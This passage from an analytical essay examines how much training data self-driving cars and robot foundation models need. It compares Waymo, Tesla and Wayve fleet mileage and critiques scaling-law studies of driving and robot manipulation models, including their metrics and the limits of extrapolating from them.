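Waymo reached driverless service with far fewer road miles. In 2020 it said that its first 10 million autonomous miles had taken ten years and the next 10 million only one, according to Kothari. It therefore had about 20 million miles, most with a test driver on board, around the time its count of driverless miles begins. Waymo drove more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its commercial driverless permit there, according to EVXL.

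Waymo also tests its software in simulation, where it has now driven over 20 billion miles. The total was smaller when Waymo began driverless service, but simulated miles probably already outnumbered road miles many times over. Simulated miles differ from road miles because engineers can run a difficult junction thousands of times with small changes, whereas a car on the road mostly records uneventful driving. But simulation only helps to the extent that the simulated road users behave like real ones.

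By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. It averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter, seven times Tesla's best week in the October comparison. In October, it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

Waymo calculates that over those 271.3 million miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (about 180 instead of about 1,020).

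Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that US regulators require, and publishes the data so that others can repeat it. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and the injury rate for crashes that people never report. It also acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. That may be right for crashes overall, including minor ones, but the gap in injury rates is so large that only a very serious bias in the data could explain it.

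### Wayve and a comparison of the three

The British company Wayve trains one neural network to turn sensor input directly into driving, an approach known as end-to-end learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, described the data by storage size rather than in hours, as "tens or hundreds of petabytes". 100 petabytes would hold 100,000 hours of driving at a terabyte per hour, or 10 million hours at 10 gigabytes per hour.

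Kendall considers the variety of training data more important than its volume. Wayve gets recordings from dash cams, vehicle fleets and carmakers, then uses software to find unusual scenes and situations that its model handles badly. Kendall credits this variety for how quickly the system adapts to new places. Journalists rode in a Nissan using Wayve's system in Tokyo four months after Wayve first drove there. Kendall is sure that scaling up the current approach would eventually produce a car that can drive anywhere, but considers the amount of data needed neither economical nor technically feasible. Kendall thinks the amount required depends on how efficiently the model learns, and Wayve is trying to reduce that amount.

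| System | Level reached | Distance beforehand | Hours at 30 mph | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2020 | Driverless in a limited area | About 20 million road miles, plus simulation | 670,000 | Cameras, radar, lidar and detailed maps |
| Tesla robotaxi, January 2026 | Driverless in part of Austin, soon after with one car at a time | About 7 billion FSD miles | 230 million | Cameras, no detailed maps |
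| Tesla customers' cars, May 2026 | Level 2 | 10 billion FSD miles | 330 million | Cameras, no detailed maps |
| Wayve | Demonstration drives in several countries | Not given | Not given | One end-to-end network, used with various sensors |

Waymo's 20 million miles would take 1.6 million hours, rather than 670,000, at the 12.5 mph average in its scaling study. That correction is small compared with the difference in mileage between the companies, since Tesla's customers had driven about 350 times as far as Waymo's cars when Tesla began offering rides without a monitor.

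### Why the mileage gives no single requirement

Tesla's total measures how far customers have driven with FSD engaged, and much of that driving is a poor source of demonstrations because the software is doing it. An uneventful hour mostly records what the model could already do. The most useful moments are probably when the driver takes over, because these resemble the expert corrections in DAgger.

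Tesla can also learn from cars that people drive themselves. Its manually driven US fleet covers more than 30 billion miles a year, three times Musk's target. The FSD total excludes those miles, but it probably includes many that Tesla never used for training. If Tesla kept one FSD hour in a thousand, its first 10 billion FSD miles would supply about 330,000 hours, less than the 447,000 in Waymo's scaling study. The real fraction could be much higher or lower.

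Sensors and maps also affect how much training data a car needs. Lidar measures distances directly with laser pulses, and a detailed map gives the car the positions of lanes and traffic lights in advance. A model with only cameras has to learn to work these out from examples, so it may need more data to become equally reliable. Elluswamy argues that Tesla's robotaxis show cameras are enough. Even if they are, Tesla could still need far more miles than Waymo did. Collecting more miles instead of adding lidar and detailed maps could make sense for Tesla, because its customers buy the cars and do the driving.

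Remote help can also reduce the training data a fleet needs. If a car can stop and get instructions from a person at a confusing roadworks site, its model doesn't have to handle every such site alone. The operator pays staff to deal with some rare situations instead of collecting enough examples for the model to learn them.

The largest difference may be where the cars drive. Waymo's 20 million miles were enough to begin in a limited area, and Tesla's robotaxis also began in one. Keeping to slow routes and mostly avoiding highways removes many situations that a company's model would otherwise have to learn. Musk mentioned no such limits in his post. Building a car that can take its owner anywhere, in any weather, is much harder, and no company in the table has done it.

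### Whether 10 billion miles was necessary

In Musk's defence, the post said that 10 billion miles were needed, not that they would be enough. Tesla still had to train a model on the data, test it and satisfy regulators. Electrek made much the same point in January while criticising Musk. It listed the training, validation and debugging still to come, and thought unsupervised FSD would probably arrive at least a year after July 2026. If Tesla meets its current target of the second quarter of 2027, Electrek's forecast will have been close, and much better than Musk's.

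The events of 2026 fit this defence fairly well, but they would fit a threshold of 8 billion or 12 billion miles, or no threshold, about as well. Tesla had one unsupervised car running at a time a couple of months before the fleet reached 10 billion miles, and was driving over half a million unsupervised miles a week five months after. It was changing its software throughout, and there was no visible jump as the total passed 10 billion.

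The figure of 10 billion miles is wrong as a claim about driving in general, because Waymo needed only about 20 million road miles to start. It could still be right for a narrower case, such as a car that drives almost anywhere using cameras and no detailed maps. Tesla hasn't built such a car yet, so the estimate may have been too low, or Tesla may have had enough data long ago and lacked something else.

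Even if the minimum were correct, it would give forecasters only the earliest possible date. In January they could extend the recent trend to predict, to within a few months, when Tesla would reach 10 billion miles. Predicting what the cars would then be able to do was much harder, and Musk's record on that is poor. In July 2025 he said the robotaxi network would probably cover half the US population by the end of the year; CleanTechnica put the actual share at zero. A more useful target would have specified the hours used in training, the roads and weather the car must handle, and an acceptable crash rate.

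Total mileage was probably not what limited Tesla most in 2026. Its fleet drives 29 million miles a day, enough to add another 10 billion in less than a year, yet customers' cars remain at Level 2. Those miles may still include too few recordings of rare dangerous situations. Testing also takes time, and Electrek stressed that Tesla would have to accept liability for crashes. If Musk is right that robotaxis and customers' cars run the same version of FSD, part of the difference between them must lie outside the trained model, in the choice of streets, the support behind the fleet and who is responsible for a crash.

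## Experiments on how driving models improve with data

Scaling experiments are a clearer guide to data needs than fleet mileage because researchers keep the method fixed while changing the amount of data.

### Waymo's 84 models

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 traffic-forecasting models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of recorded driving, which they round to 500,000. The recordings cover 5.6 million miles, all with Waymo's safety drivers at the wheel. A model's loss is higher when it assigns a lower probability to what the road users actually did.

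The researchers set seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. A given budget allows a large model trained on few examples or a small model trained on many, so they tried a range of model sizes at each budget and found which gave the lowest loss. The best number of parameters N and of training examples D grew with computing power C roughly as N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44. With ten times the computing power, a developer should use 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. The researchers say the model should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data, based on the ratio of the two exponents. The exponents' margins of error, ±0.08 and ±0.06, allow a ratio from 1.1 to 1.9.

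Driving still needs a lot of data. At the same computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves far more computing power for examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need the extra examples because unusual manoeuvres are scattered among long stretches of driving straight. They also suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge than language, in which case a small model may be enough. D also counts repeated passes over the same recordings, so the formula is a guide to how long to train and only indirectly to how much driving to record.

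For the closed-loop tests, the researchers briefly retrained the models to follow a route, then had each one drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A test counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as the training budget grew, following a curve of the same shape as the loss curve, which is good evidence that lower average error can lead to better driving. But the failure count combines collisions with cases where the car was merely slow. The larger budgets were also used for bigger models as well as more examples, so we can't tell from the curve what more hours of driving data alone would have done.

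A smaller experiment tested whether a car can learn from the traffic around it. The researchers trained models only on the paths of other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car's path. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrated driving. All the data came from Waymo's sensors, so observed driving could be less useful when the video comes from other sources.

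### NVIDIA's price for the next few per cent

NVIDIA's study comes closer to showing how many hours of data an improvement requires, because Naumann and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the network the same. Their main measure is the distance between the car's predicted position three seconds ahead and its actual position. The average error was 0.936 metres with 4,096 hours of data and 0.912 metres with 8,192, so doubling the data reduced it by 2.6%.

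The researchers then used their fitted curve to estimate how many more hours of data further gains would require. The last two rows of this table are estimates for larger gains, calculated from their published constants.

| Reduction in error | Hours needed beyond the first 8,192 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 |
| 3% | 29,000 |
| 5% | 273,000 |
| 6% | About 3.6 million |
| 7% | No amount is enough |

The 5% gain reduces the error by less than 5 centimetres. Beyond 8,192 hours, more data can reduce the error by at most about 6.6%, because the curve levels off at about 93% of the error at that point. A larger network reached the same accuracy with much less data, so this limit is specific to the network tested and doesn't apply to driving in general.

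The closed-loop plateau at 256 hours appeared in a test on two quiet highway scenes, where the car mainly had to stay in its lane. Neither altering the training images to suit the simulator nor enlarging the planning part of the network helped. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute the plateau to errors building up under imitation learning, and suggest DAgger as one remedy.

It is unclear why Waymo's models improved in closed loop when NVIDIA's didn't. Waymo had over 50 times as much data, and its models didn't have to interpret a simulator's camera images, which differ from real ones.

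### Predicting images as well as actions

A model can sometimes learn more from the same recordings if it has to predict more than a few points along a path. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained their models to predict camera images too, which provides many more predictions to correct during training. They tested two large vision-language models, one that converts images into tokens and one that keeps them as continuous features. The table gives the average error of the predicted path in metres.

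| Model | Also predicts images | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | No | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Token model | Yes | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Feature model | No | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Feature model | Yes | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

Image prediction made additional data much more useful to the token model. Going from 700,000 frames to 70 million reduced the model's error by 34% with image prediction and by only 4% without it. Li and colleagues conclude that image prediction "amplifies the data scaling law", but the feature model's results don't support this. There, the benefit of image prediction shrank from 20% with the smallest dataset to 4% with the largest. Its effect on the feature model's collision rate was mixed, with the rate 11% worse at 700,000 frames and 16% better at 70 million. The test set had only 100 scenarios, so some of this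 may be noise.

Even so, a forecaster who had extrapolated the token model's first curve would have concluded that more data was nearly useless, when the problem was the training task.

### From an exponent to a number of hours

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a project with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations. The largest set was about 30,000 hours. The average error of the predicted path was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188. The published curve doesn't level off at a minimum error, so it is easy to calculate how much data it implies for a given error.

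At that rate, halving the error would take 2^(1/0.188), or about 40, times the data, which means going from 30,000 hours to 1.2 million. A 20% reduction would take 3.3 times the data, or about 98,000 hours.

Zheng and colleagues give no margin of error for the exponent, but they report a correlation of −0.963. With their six dataset sizes, this implies a 95% range of roughly 0.115 to 0.261. The table shows how the amount of data needed to halve the error varies across that range.

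| Exponent | Floor, as a share of the present error | Data needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.261 | None | 14 times | 430,000 |
| 0.188 | None | 40 times | 1.2 million |
| 0.115 | None | 415 times | 12 million |
| 0.188 | 20% | 184 times | 5.5 million |
| 0.188 | 50% or more | No amount is enough | None |

The rows with a floor are only illustrations, because refitting the curve with a floor would also change the exponent. But the statistical uncertainty alone spans a factor of nearly 30.

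All these figures also assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. Naumann and colleagues checked this by fitting a curve to results from up to 2,048 hours of data and using it to predict how many hours would be needed to match the accuracy they had measured at 8,192 hours. The curve predicted 4,793 hours, about 40% too low. For turns, it predicted 2,789 hours, about a third of the true figure. They were extrapolating by a factor of four, whereas halving the error on Li Auto's curve means extrapolating by a factor of 40.

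Some extrapolations work well. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of models that generate driving video, predicted the loss of a model eight times larger than any used for the fit to within 3.6%. But when the curve is nearly flat, a small error in loss can become a large error in hours. On NVIDIA's curve, reducing the model's error by 3.6% raises the requirement from 8,192 hours to about 60,000. The video study also found that repeated passes over its 5,500 hours were about as useful as new recordings, so the number of hours was not yet limiting its models.

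### Why the curves give no figure for Level 4

Whether a car is ready for Level 4 driving depends on how often it fails dangerously, and none of these studies measured that on real roads. An average error in metres doesn't convert into crashes per million miles, because a car a metre behind its expected position may only have pulled away gently, while one a metre to the left may be in the path of a lorry.

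The average also gives almost no weight to rare events, so a car could become much safer or much more dangerous with no visible change in the loss. Suppose that one training example in 100,000 shows a dangerous situation, and that the model's error there is ten times its usual error. Halving that error would improve the average by 0.005%, too little to see on any of these curves.

In NVIDIA's data, the car is keeping its lane 92% of the time. Adding two side cameras reduced the error in lane changes and turns by 4 to 5% but barely changed the overall error. In Li Auto's simulator, the scores for following the route and making progress rose steadily with more data. The scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, or about 1,500 to 5,300 hours.

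Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside models to see which abilities improved with more data. They trained small models on between 100 and 80,000 nine-second scenes, up to about 200 hours. They then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted where the model's own car would be one to four seconds later, and another predicted where nearby vehicles would be.

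In the models trained by imitation, the probe for the car's own path scored above 50% on F1, a standard accuracy measure, while the probe for other vehicles stayed below 10%. Information about other vehicles peaked at around 10,000 scenes and then declined slightly, while information about the car's own path levelled off. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. Over 80% of the recorded paths were straight or otherwise unremarkable, so a model could do well on most of them while making little use of information about other vehicles.

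These models had only 1.4 million parameters, and a larger one might have kept improving. Jeon and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning in simulation. Trained on 10,000 scenes, it hit other vehicles in 2.3% of tests, compared with 7.3% for the imitation model trained on 80,000. A forecast based on the imitation models' results would not have accounted for this way of reducing the need for recordings.

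### Choosing scenes instead of adding hours

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a few well-chosen recordings could replace many random ones. They added examples of two kinds of scene that their model handled badly, while keeping the total amount of training data constant. The first, moving from a side road onto a main highway, had only 643 examples in a dataset of about 2 million. Raising that to 2,569 reduced the error in those scenes by about a quarter. The second was a lane change involving a side road, where raising the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced the error by a third.

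The overall curve predicts a reduction of about 23% when the whole dataset grows fourfold, so quadrupling only the relevant examples worked at least as well for those scenes. It also took far less data. The 1,926 extra highway examples come to about 14 hours of driving, while quadrupling the full dataset would add about 45,000 hours. The researchers report the effect only for the kinds of scene they added, so the model may have become slightly worse at others.

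A developer may not need to collect every rare scene, though. When the same researchers removed all examples of steering around obstacles on highways from the training data, a model trained on 2 million demonstrations handled those scenes about as well as similar ones it had trained on. It had apparently combined what it learned from fast driving and from steering around obstacles at low speed. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations did much worse, so the larger volume of data helped.

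Rarity and difficulty are also imperfect guides to which clips are useful for training. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, grouped driving clips by city and ran small trials to fit a curve for each city, which predicted how much more clips would improve the driving score. Their program then repeatedly added a clip from the city with the largest predicted gain. It matched the result of training on the full dataset with 42% fewer clips, and beat simpler selection methods with up to about 80% less data. Within each city, it started with clips on which the current model already scored well rather than clips on which it failed. The larger of their two pools held only about 88 hours of clips, so the savings may not be as large on an industrial dataset.

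Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, estimated how each simulated demonstration would affect a particular model's driving and kept the quarter expected to help most. On a standard test, the model scored 84.8 with real data only, 85.5 with all the simulated data added, 85.7 with a random quarter and 88.3 with the selected quarter. On a harder test, the selected quarter again beat both the full set and the random quarter, though another selection method scored higher. The demonstrations that helped most also differed between models, so the same hour of driving can be more useful to one developer than to another, even if they have the same goal.

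Selecting useful scenes reduces the amount of training data needed, but a company still has to find them. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of difficult driving, Waymo used hand-written rules and a multimodal language model to search logs covering millions of miles, most of them uneventful. If the highway scenes in Li Auto's dataset are as rare on the road as they were in the recordings, the company would have to record and search about 45,000 hours of driving to find another 1,926 by chance, and would keep only 14 of those hours. It could avoid most of that work by sending drivers to the right junctions, but only for situations that it already knows its cars handle badly and that it can safely stage or seek out.

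## Experiments on how robot models improve with data

Robot researchers run similar experiments but add a step, because most of the hours in their largest datasets come from people, while the finished model has to control a robot. They pretrain several models on different amounts of human data, then post-train each on the same robot demonstrations and compare the results.

### Power laws and model size

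*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), from the startup Generalist, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist later said that the recordings came from people with wearable devices, not from robots.

Generalist pretrained models on different subsets of the data, post-trained them on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far their predicted actions were from the recorded ones. The error followed a power law, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the number of pretraining trajectories and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. The company says it can use the curve to estimate how much data it needs to reach a target error, and that such estimates guide its discussions with partners. For a job that includes sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes, it predicts the error after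 1 billion trajectories.

How far that prediction extrapolates depends on what counts as a trajectory. If each trajectory is one attempt at a task and lasts 7 to 95 seconds, as in the datasets compared earlier, a billion of them is 2 to 26 million hours, or 7 to 98 times the data Generalist had. If each is a one-second window, a billion is about 278,000 hours, which is almost no extrapolation. The formula also sets no minimum error, and it doesn't predict the task success a customer cares about, such as how many shirts the robot will hang up properly.

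Generalist tested its models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. Models with more pretraining data succeeded more often after post-training on 5.6 hours of data for the task. The best success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from using the full pretraining dataset and over 550 hours of task data, so pretraining had not removed the need for recordings of the task.

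The amount of data a model can use depends on the model's size. Generalist's models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

Xiaomi also compared model sizes using the same 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports success rates of 61% with 2 billion parameters, 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10 billion. Xiaomi's researchers concluded from the prediction errors that data was the main bottleneck. The robot trials make this less clear, because moving from the small model to the middle one raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, while doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised it by 6.

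More computing power can also improve a model without any new recordings. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on one collection of robot data with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. These models predict how a given movement will change the scene, and the robot uses these predictions to search for movements that should lead to a goal image. Prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew. Only models trained with more than 10^22 calculations could solve the simulated tasks that involved moving objects.

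### How much of GEN-1's improvement came from data

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which it had pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices. Generalist reported an average success rate of 99% on selected tasks, with about one hour of robot data for each.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
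| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because both figures are for GEN-0 and only one version was pretrained. The rise from 64% to 99% is much harder to interpret, because between GEN-0 and GEN-1 Generalist increased the computing power, improved the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. The company says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model.

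The dataset nearly doubled, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. On a power law with an exponent of 0.3, that much extra data would reduce prediction error by about 17%. For data alone to explain the fall in failures, the exponent would have to be nearly 6. Failures can fall faster than prediction error, since a slightly more accurate grip may keep a robot from dropping a phone, but most of the improvement probably came from the other changes. Training GEN-1 with its new methods on the original 270,000 hours would help show how much those changes contributed, but the announcement includes no such test.

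Generalist also says that it did not reach 99% on some tasks. The averages in the table come from three repetitive tasks with clear end points, so they are weak evidence of how much data a robot would need for varied housework.

### How far the curves reach

A dataset can be much larger than the portion used to measure scaling. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of gripper data, but its computing budget limited the scaling test to about 20,000. It pretrained models on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then had robots tidy shoes, pack bags, organise tables and tidy sofas in rooms they had never seen. The success rate was 26% with no gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000.

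Xiaomi's project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports "no signs of saturation" in these results, but the gains are getting smaller. The two doublings from 2,500 to 10,000 hours added about 8 points each, and the doubling to 20,000 added 6. If every further doubling also added 6 points, the full 100,000 hours would give about 89%, but the published comparison stops at 20,000. The low end of the curve is also uncertain, because models trained on the two smallest subsets started getting worse at predicting new recordings, and the researchers stopped training them early.

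Xiaomi still used robot data alongside gripper data. Its post-training set has about 10,000 hours, including more than 7,200 from its own robots, although the scaling test used only a varied subset of those.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video with tracked hands. It tested them on a wheeled humanoid with 22-joint hands, whose base and torso were kept still. The five tasks ranged from rolling up a shirt to moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000.

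The error L in predicting human hand movements fitted the formula L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D) almost perfectly. The paper defines D as hours, but that would make the squared error negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours. The error then reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the real curve must flatten before that. Extending the completion scores in the same way gives a perfect score on the five tasks at about 170,000 hours. A forecaster could therefore get very different answers from the same experiment. The researchers decline to extrapolate.

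Their robots also needed more than video. Each task had 20 to 100 teleoperated demonstrations, and the best results came after an extra training stage with 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. In this data, people and robots did similar tasks in matching scenes with the same camera positions. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with 88% success. Models that had skipped either the 20,000 hours of ordinary video or the extra stage failed.

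*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) isolates the effect of human data better than most experiments do, because it kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed. It compared five amounts of human data, from none to 7,831 hours, on four real tasks with 20 trials each. Success rose with every increase in human data.

Dyna Robotics tested the widest range of data sizes. In August 2026, it announced that it had pretrained its Dyna-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video. According to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company compared pretraining on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours. After robot post-training, the scores on 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%.

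One of the tasks, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. If all 14 tasks count equally, that task provided 6.4 of the last 8 points, and the others gained less than 2 points each on average. Nobody could have used the lockbox results at smaller scales to predict this jump. Wing also estimated that robots would need a million hours, but of robot data. Dyna used human video, so its 53% doesn't refute that estimate, but it does show that a million hours of human video is not enough with this method.

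### More hours compared with better methods

In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video, then post-trained each model on 50 simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. Success stayed between 87% and 89% in scenes like those in the demonstrations, however much video they used, but the video helped when they changed the scene. They released their data, code and models, so other groups can repeat the experiments.

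| Hours of human video | Success with new backgrounds | Success with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The researchers fitted the line S = a + b log₁₀(H), where S is the success rate and H is the hours of video. Between 100 and 50,000 hours, each tenfold increase in video added about 9 percentage points in the test with new backgrounds and 8 in the test with everything varied. At that pace, reaching 90% success would take about 4 million hours in the first test and more than 40 billion in the second.

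The same group's later results show why the 40 billion figure should not be treated as a requirement. Their finished model used the same 50,000 hours of pretraining but added wrist cameras, a training stage on about 1,000 hours of video that included wrist views, and longer post-training. It scored 68.9% with everything varied. On the line above, a gain of that size would take nearly 2,000 times as much video. Another version, which also trained on robot data and received a picture of the desired result, scored 84.6%.

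On real robots, the researchers compared only models with and without the video. After they changed the tablecloth or the lighting, average success on four tasks was 67.5% with the video and 2.5% without it. The benefit was large, but we can't estimate from only two data points how many hours of video were necessary.

### Why variety counts for more than repeated hours

In 2024, Hu and colleagues measured how robots trained by imitation learning improve with data. As Zheng and colleagues summarise the study, the robots' performance in new settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. A robot that had watched someone load a dishwasher 50 times in one kitchen, for instance, would see nearly the same plates, light and habits in the 51st demonstration, whereas a different kitchen might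 have a different rack and no space to put the plates down.

A formula from survey statistics illustrates how little information additional correlated data can add. If any two hours from the same home have a correlation of ρ, then n hours from that home contain as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent hours. With ρ = 0.1, 100 hours from one home are equivalent to about 9 independent hours, and 1,000 are equivalent to just under 10. One hour from each of 100 unrelated homes gives 100 independent hours. The formula is for estimating an average rather than training a network, so these numbers are only an illustration.

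In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues tested the effect of variety directly by building two series of datasets from the same 5,000 hours. In one series, the smaller datasets also had less variety, so the 100-hour set covered 62 tasks and 222 scenes. In the other, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. Success rose faster with hours when variety grew too. With new backgrounds, it rose by an extra 4.7 points for each tenfold increase in hours. The researchers concluded that developers should increase variety and hours together.

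Both series end at the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper line must start lower. The fitted slopes imply that, at 100 hours, spreading the recordings over all the tasks and scenes raised the success rate with new backgrounds by about 8 points. A company with a small budget should therefore record a little in many places rather than wait until it can afford more hours.

For this reason, hours alone describe a dataset poorly. According to the project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi's 100,000 hours cover more than 1,700 scenarios, an average of at most about 59 hours each. A forecaster who assumes that the next 100,000 hours will be as useful as the first is also assuming that the company will keep finding new places and new kinds of work at the same rate.

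### What an hour of human recording is worth in robot hours

Forecasting would be much easier if an hour of human data could always replace the same amount of robot data. Three recent papers allow a rough calculation of this ratio. *HumanNet* (2026) compares 1,000 hours of first-person video with 100 hours of robot data. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares equal amounts of human and robot data, from 100 to 5,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* includes a similar comparison with simulated tasks.

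| Source | What the researchers compared | Human hours worth one robot hour |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanNet* | Prediction error on robot tasks | About 10 |
| Ma and colleagues, *HumanScale* | Prediction error, tasks included in post-training | About 0.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, *HumanScale* | Prediction error, other tasks | No rate: 100 human hours beat 5,000 robot hours |
| Ma and colleagues, *Open-HumanWAM* | Success in changed scenes, 100 hours of each | Slightly more than 1 |
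| Ma and colleagues, *Open-HumanWAM* | Success, 1,000 human hours against 5,000 robot hours | Less than 0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, *Open-HumanWAM* | Human video replacing demonstrations of the final tasks | Up to about 430 |

The papers share an author, Daquan Zhou, so rivalry between labs is an unlikely explanation for the range.

Part of the explanation is that the robot data lacks variety. *HumanScale* found that more robot data barely changed the error on tasks outside the post-training set, and attributed this to the data being recorded in a limited number of laboratory setups. A robot dataset from thousands of homes might do much better. If so, the comparison reflects where robot data has been recorded so far more than how useful robot data can be.

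The comparison between human and robot data also depends on whether data is measured in hours or trajectories. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 trajectories, while 100 hours of robot data contained 8,000, because teleoperated robots move slowly and often stand idle. On the tasks included in post-training, about 1,500 hours of human data matched 5,000 hours of robot data, so human data was more useful per hour. But if the number of trajectories per hour stays the same in larger datasets, the human data contained about 675,000 trajectories and the robot data about 400,000, which would make human data less useful per trajectory.

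The 430 in the table comes from a different stage of training. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model with 5,000 hours of video and 25 demonstrations per task did better in changed scenes than one with 500 hours and 50 demonstrations per task. The extra 4,500 hours of video more than made up for having 1,250 fewer demonstrations across the 50 tasks. At an assumed 30 seconds each, those demonstrations would take about 10 hours to record, a ratio of about 430 hours of video to one hour of demonstrations. But the developer can reuse the video for every later task, so the hours of video per task fall as the robot learns more tasks.

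Processing can also change how useful an hour of video is. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 hours of video to predict only what would happen next, and another to also predict hand movements for about half of the video. With new backgrounds, the first succeeded 13% of the time and the second 35%. In a separate test, putting hand movements from different datasets into the same coordinates raised the success rate from 43% to 52%. Dyna Robotics promotes "pure video" as a way around the shortage of action data. It had up to 1,000 times as many hours, so video without hand tracking may become more useful at that scale.

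An hour of robot data probably has no fixed equivalent in hours of human video, because the two partly serve different purposes. Human video shows the model many objects and places, while robot data trains it to control a particular body. The clearest example is the paired data in *EgoScale*, which included 4 hours of robot data that made one-shot learning possible when thousands more hours of video might not have.

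The real-robot evidence for human video is also weaker than it looks. In the robot trials in *HumanScale*, pretraining on human video raised success by 52.5 points on familiar objects and 90 on new ones, compared with a model that had no robot or human pretraining. The abstract seems to say that these gains were over an equal amount of robot data, but *HumanScale* compares human data with robot data only by prediction error.

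### From prediction error to general-purpose work

Forecasters can use curves of prediction error only if lower error means a more capable robot, which it often does. Zheng and colleagues found that error on human video closely tracked how much of each task the robot completed, and Zholus and colleagues found a strong correlation between their models' error and success at planning. But Allshire and colleagues reported a case where the standard loss rose while the robot improved, and Generalist's own results depend heavily on which measure is used.

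Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from its data suppliers. The model trained on a dataset that combined two collection styles had the highest average prediction error on dexterous tasks. On a measure of whether a model's predictions stay close to plausible actions, the same dataset came second on dexterous tasks and first on two other groups of tasks. The best dataset depends on how the developer plans to train the model next. Generalist says that a model with low scores on both measures is suited to further training on demonstrations, while one with a high prediction error and a low score on the other measure can help with reinforcement learning.

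The blog post *Scaling Blind* argues that the industry has no accepted way to tell from a dataset whether it will produce a better robot. Generalist's comparisons partly address this, but they require training a model on each dataset first, which data buyers usually can't do.

Generalist, Dyna and Xiaomi each tested their own models, mostly on tasks they chose and often with few trials. When Xiaomi gave its model four times as much data on refilling a printer, success fell from 70% to 60%, but each result came from ten trials, so the difference was one attempt. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

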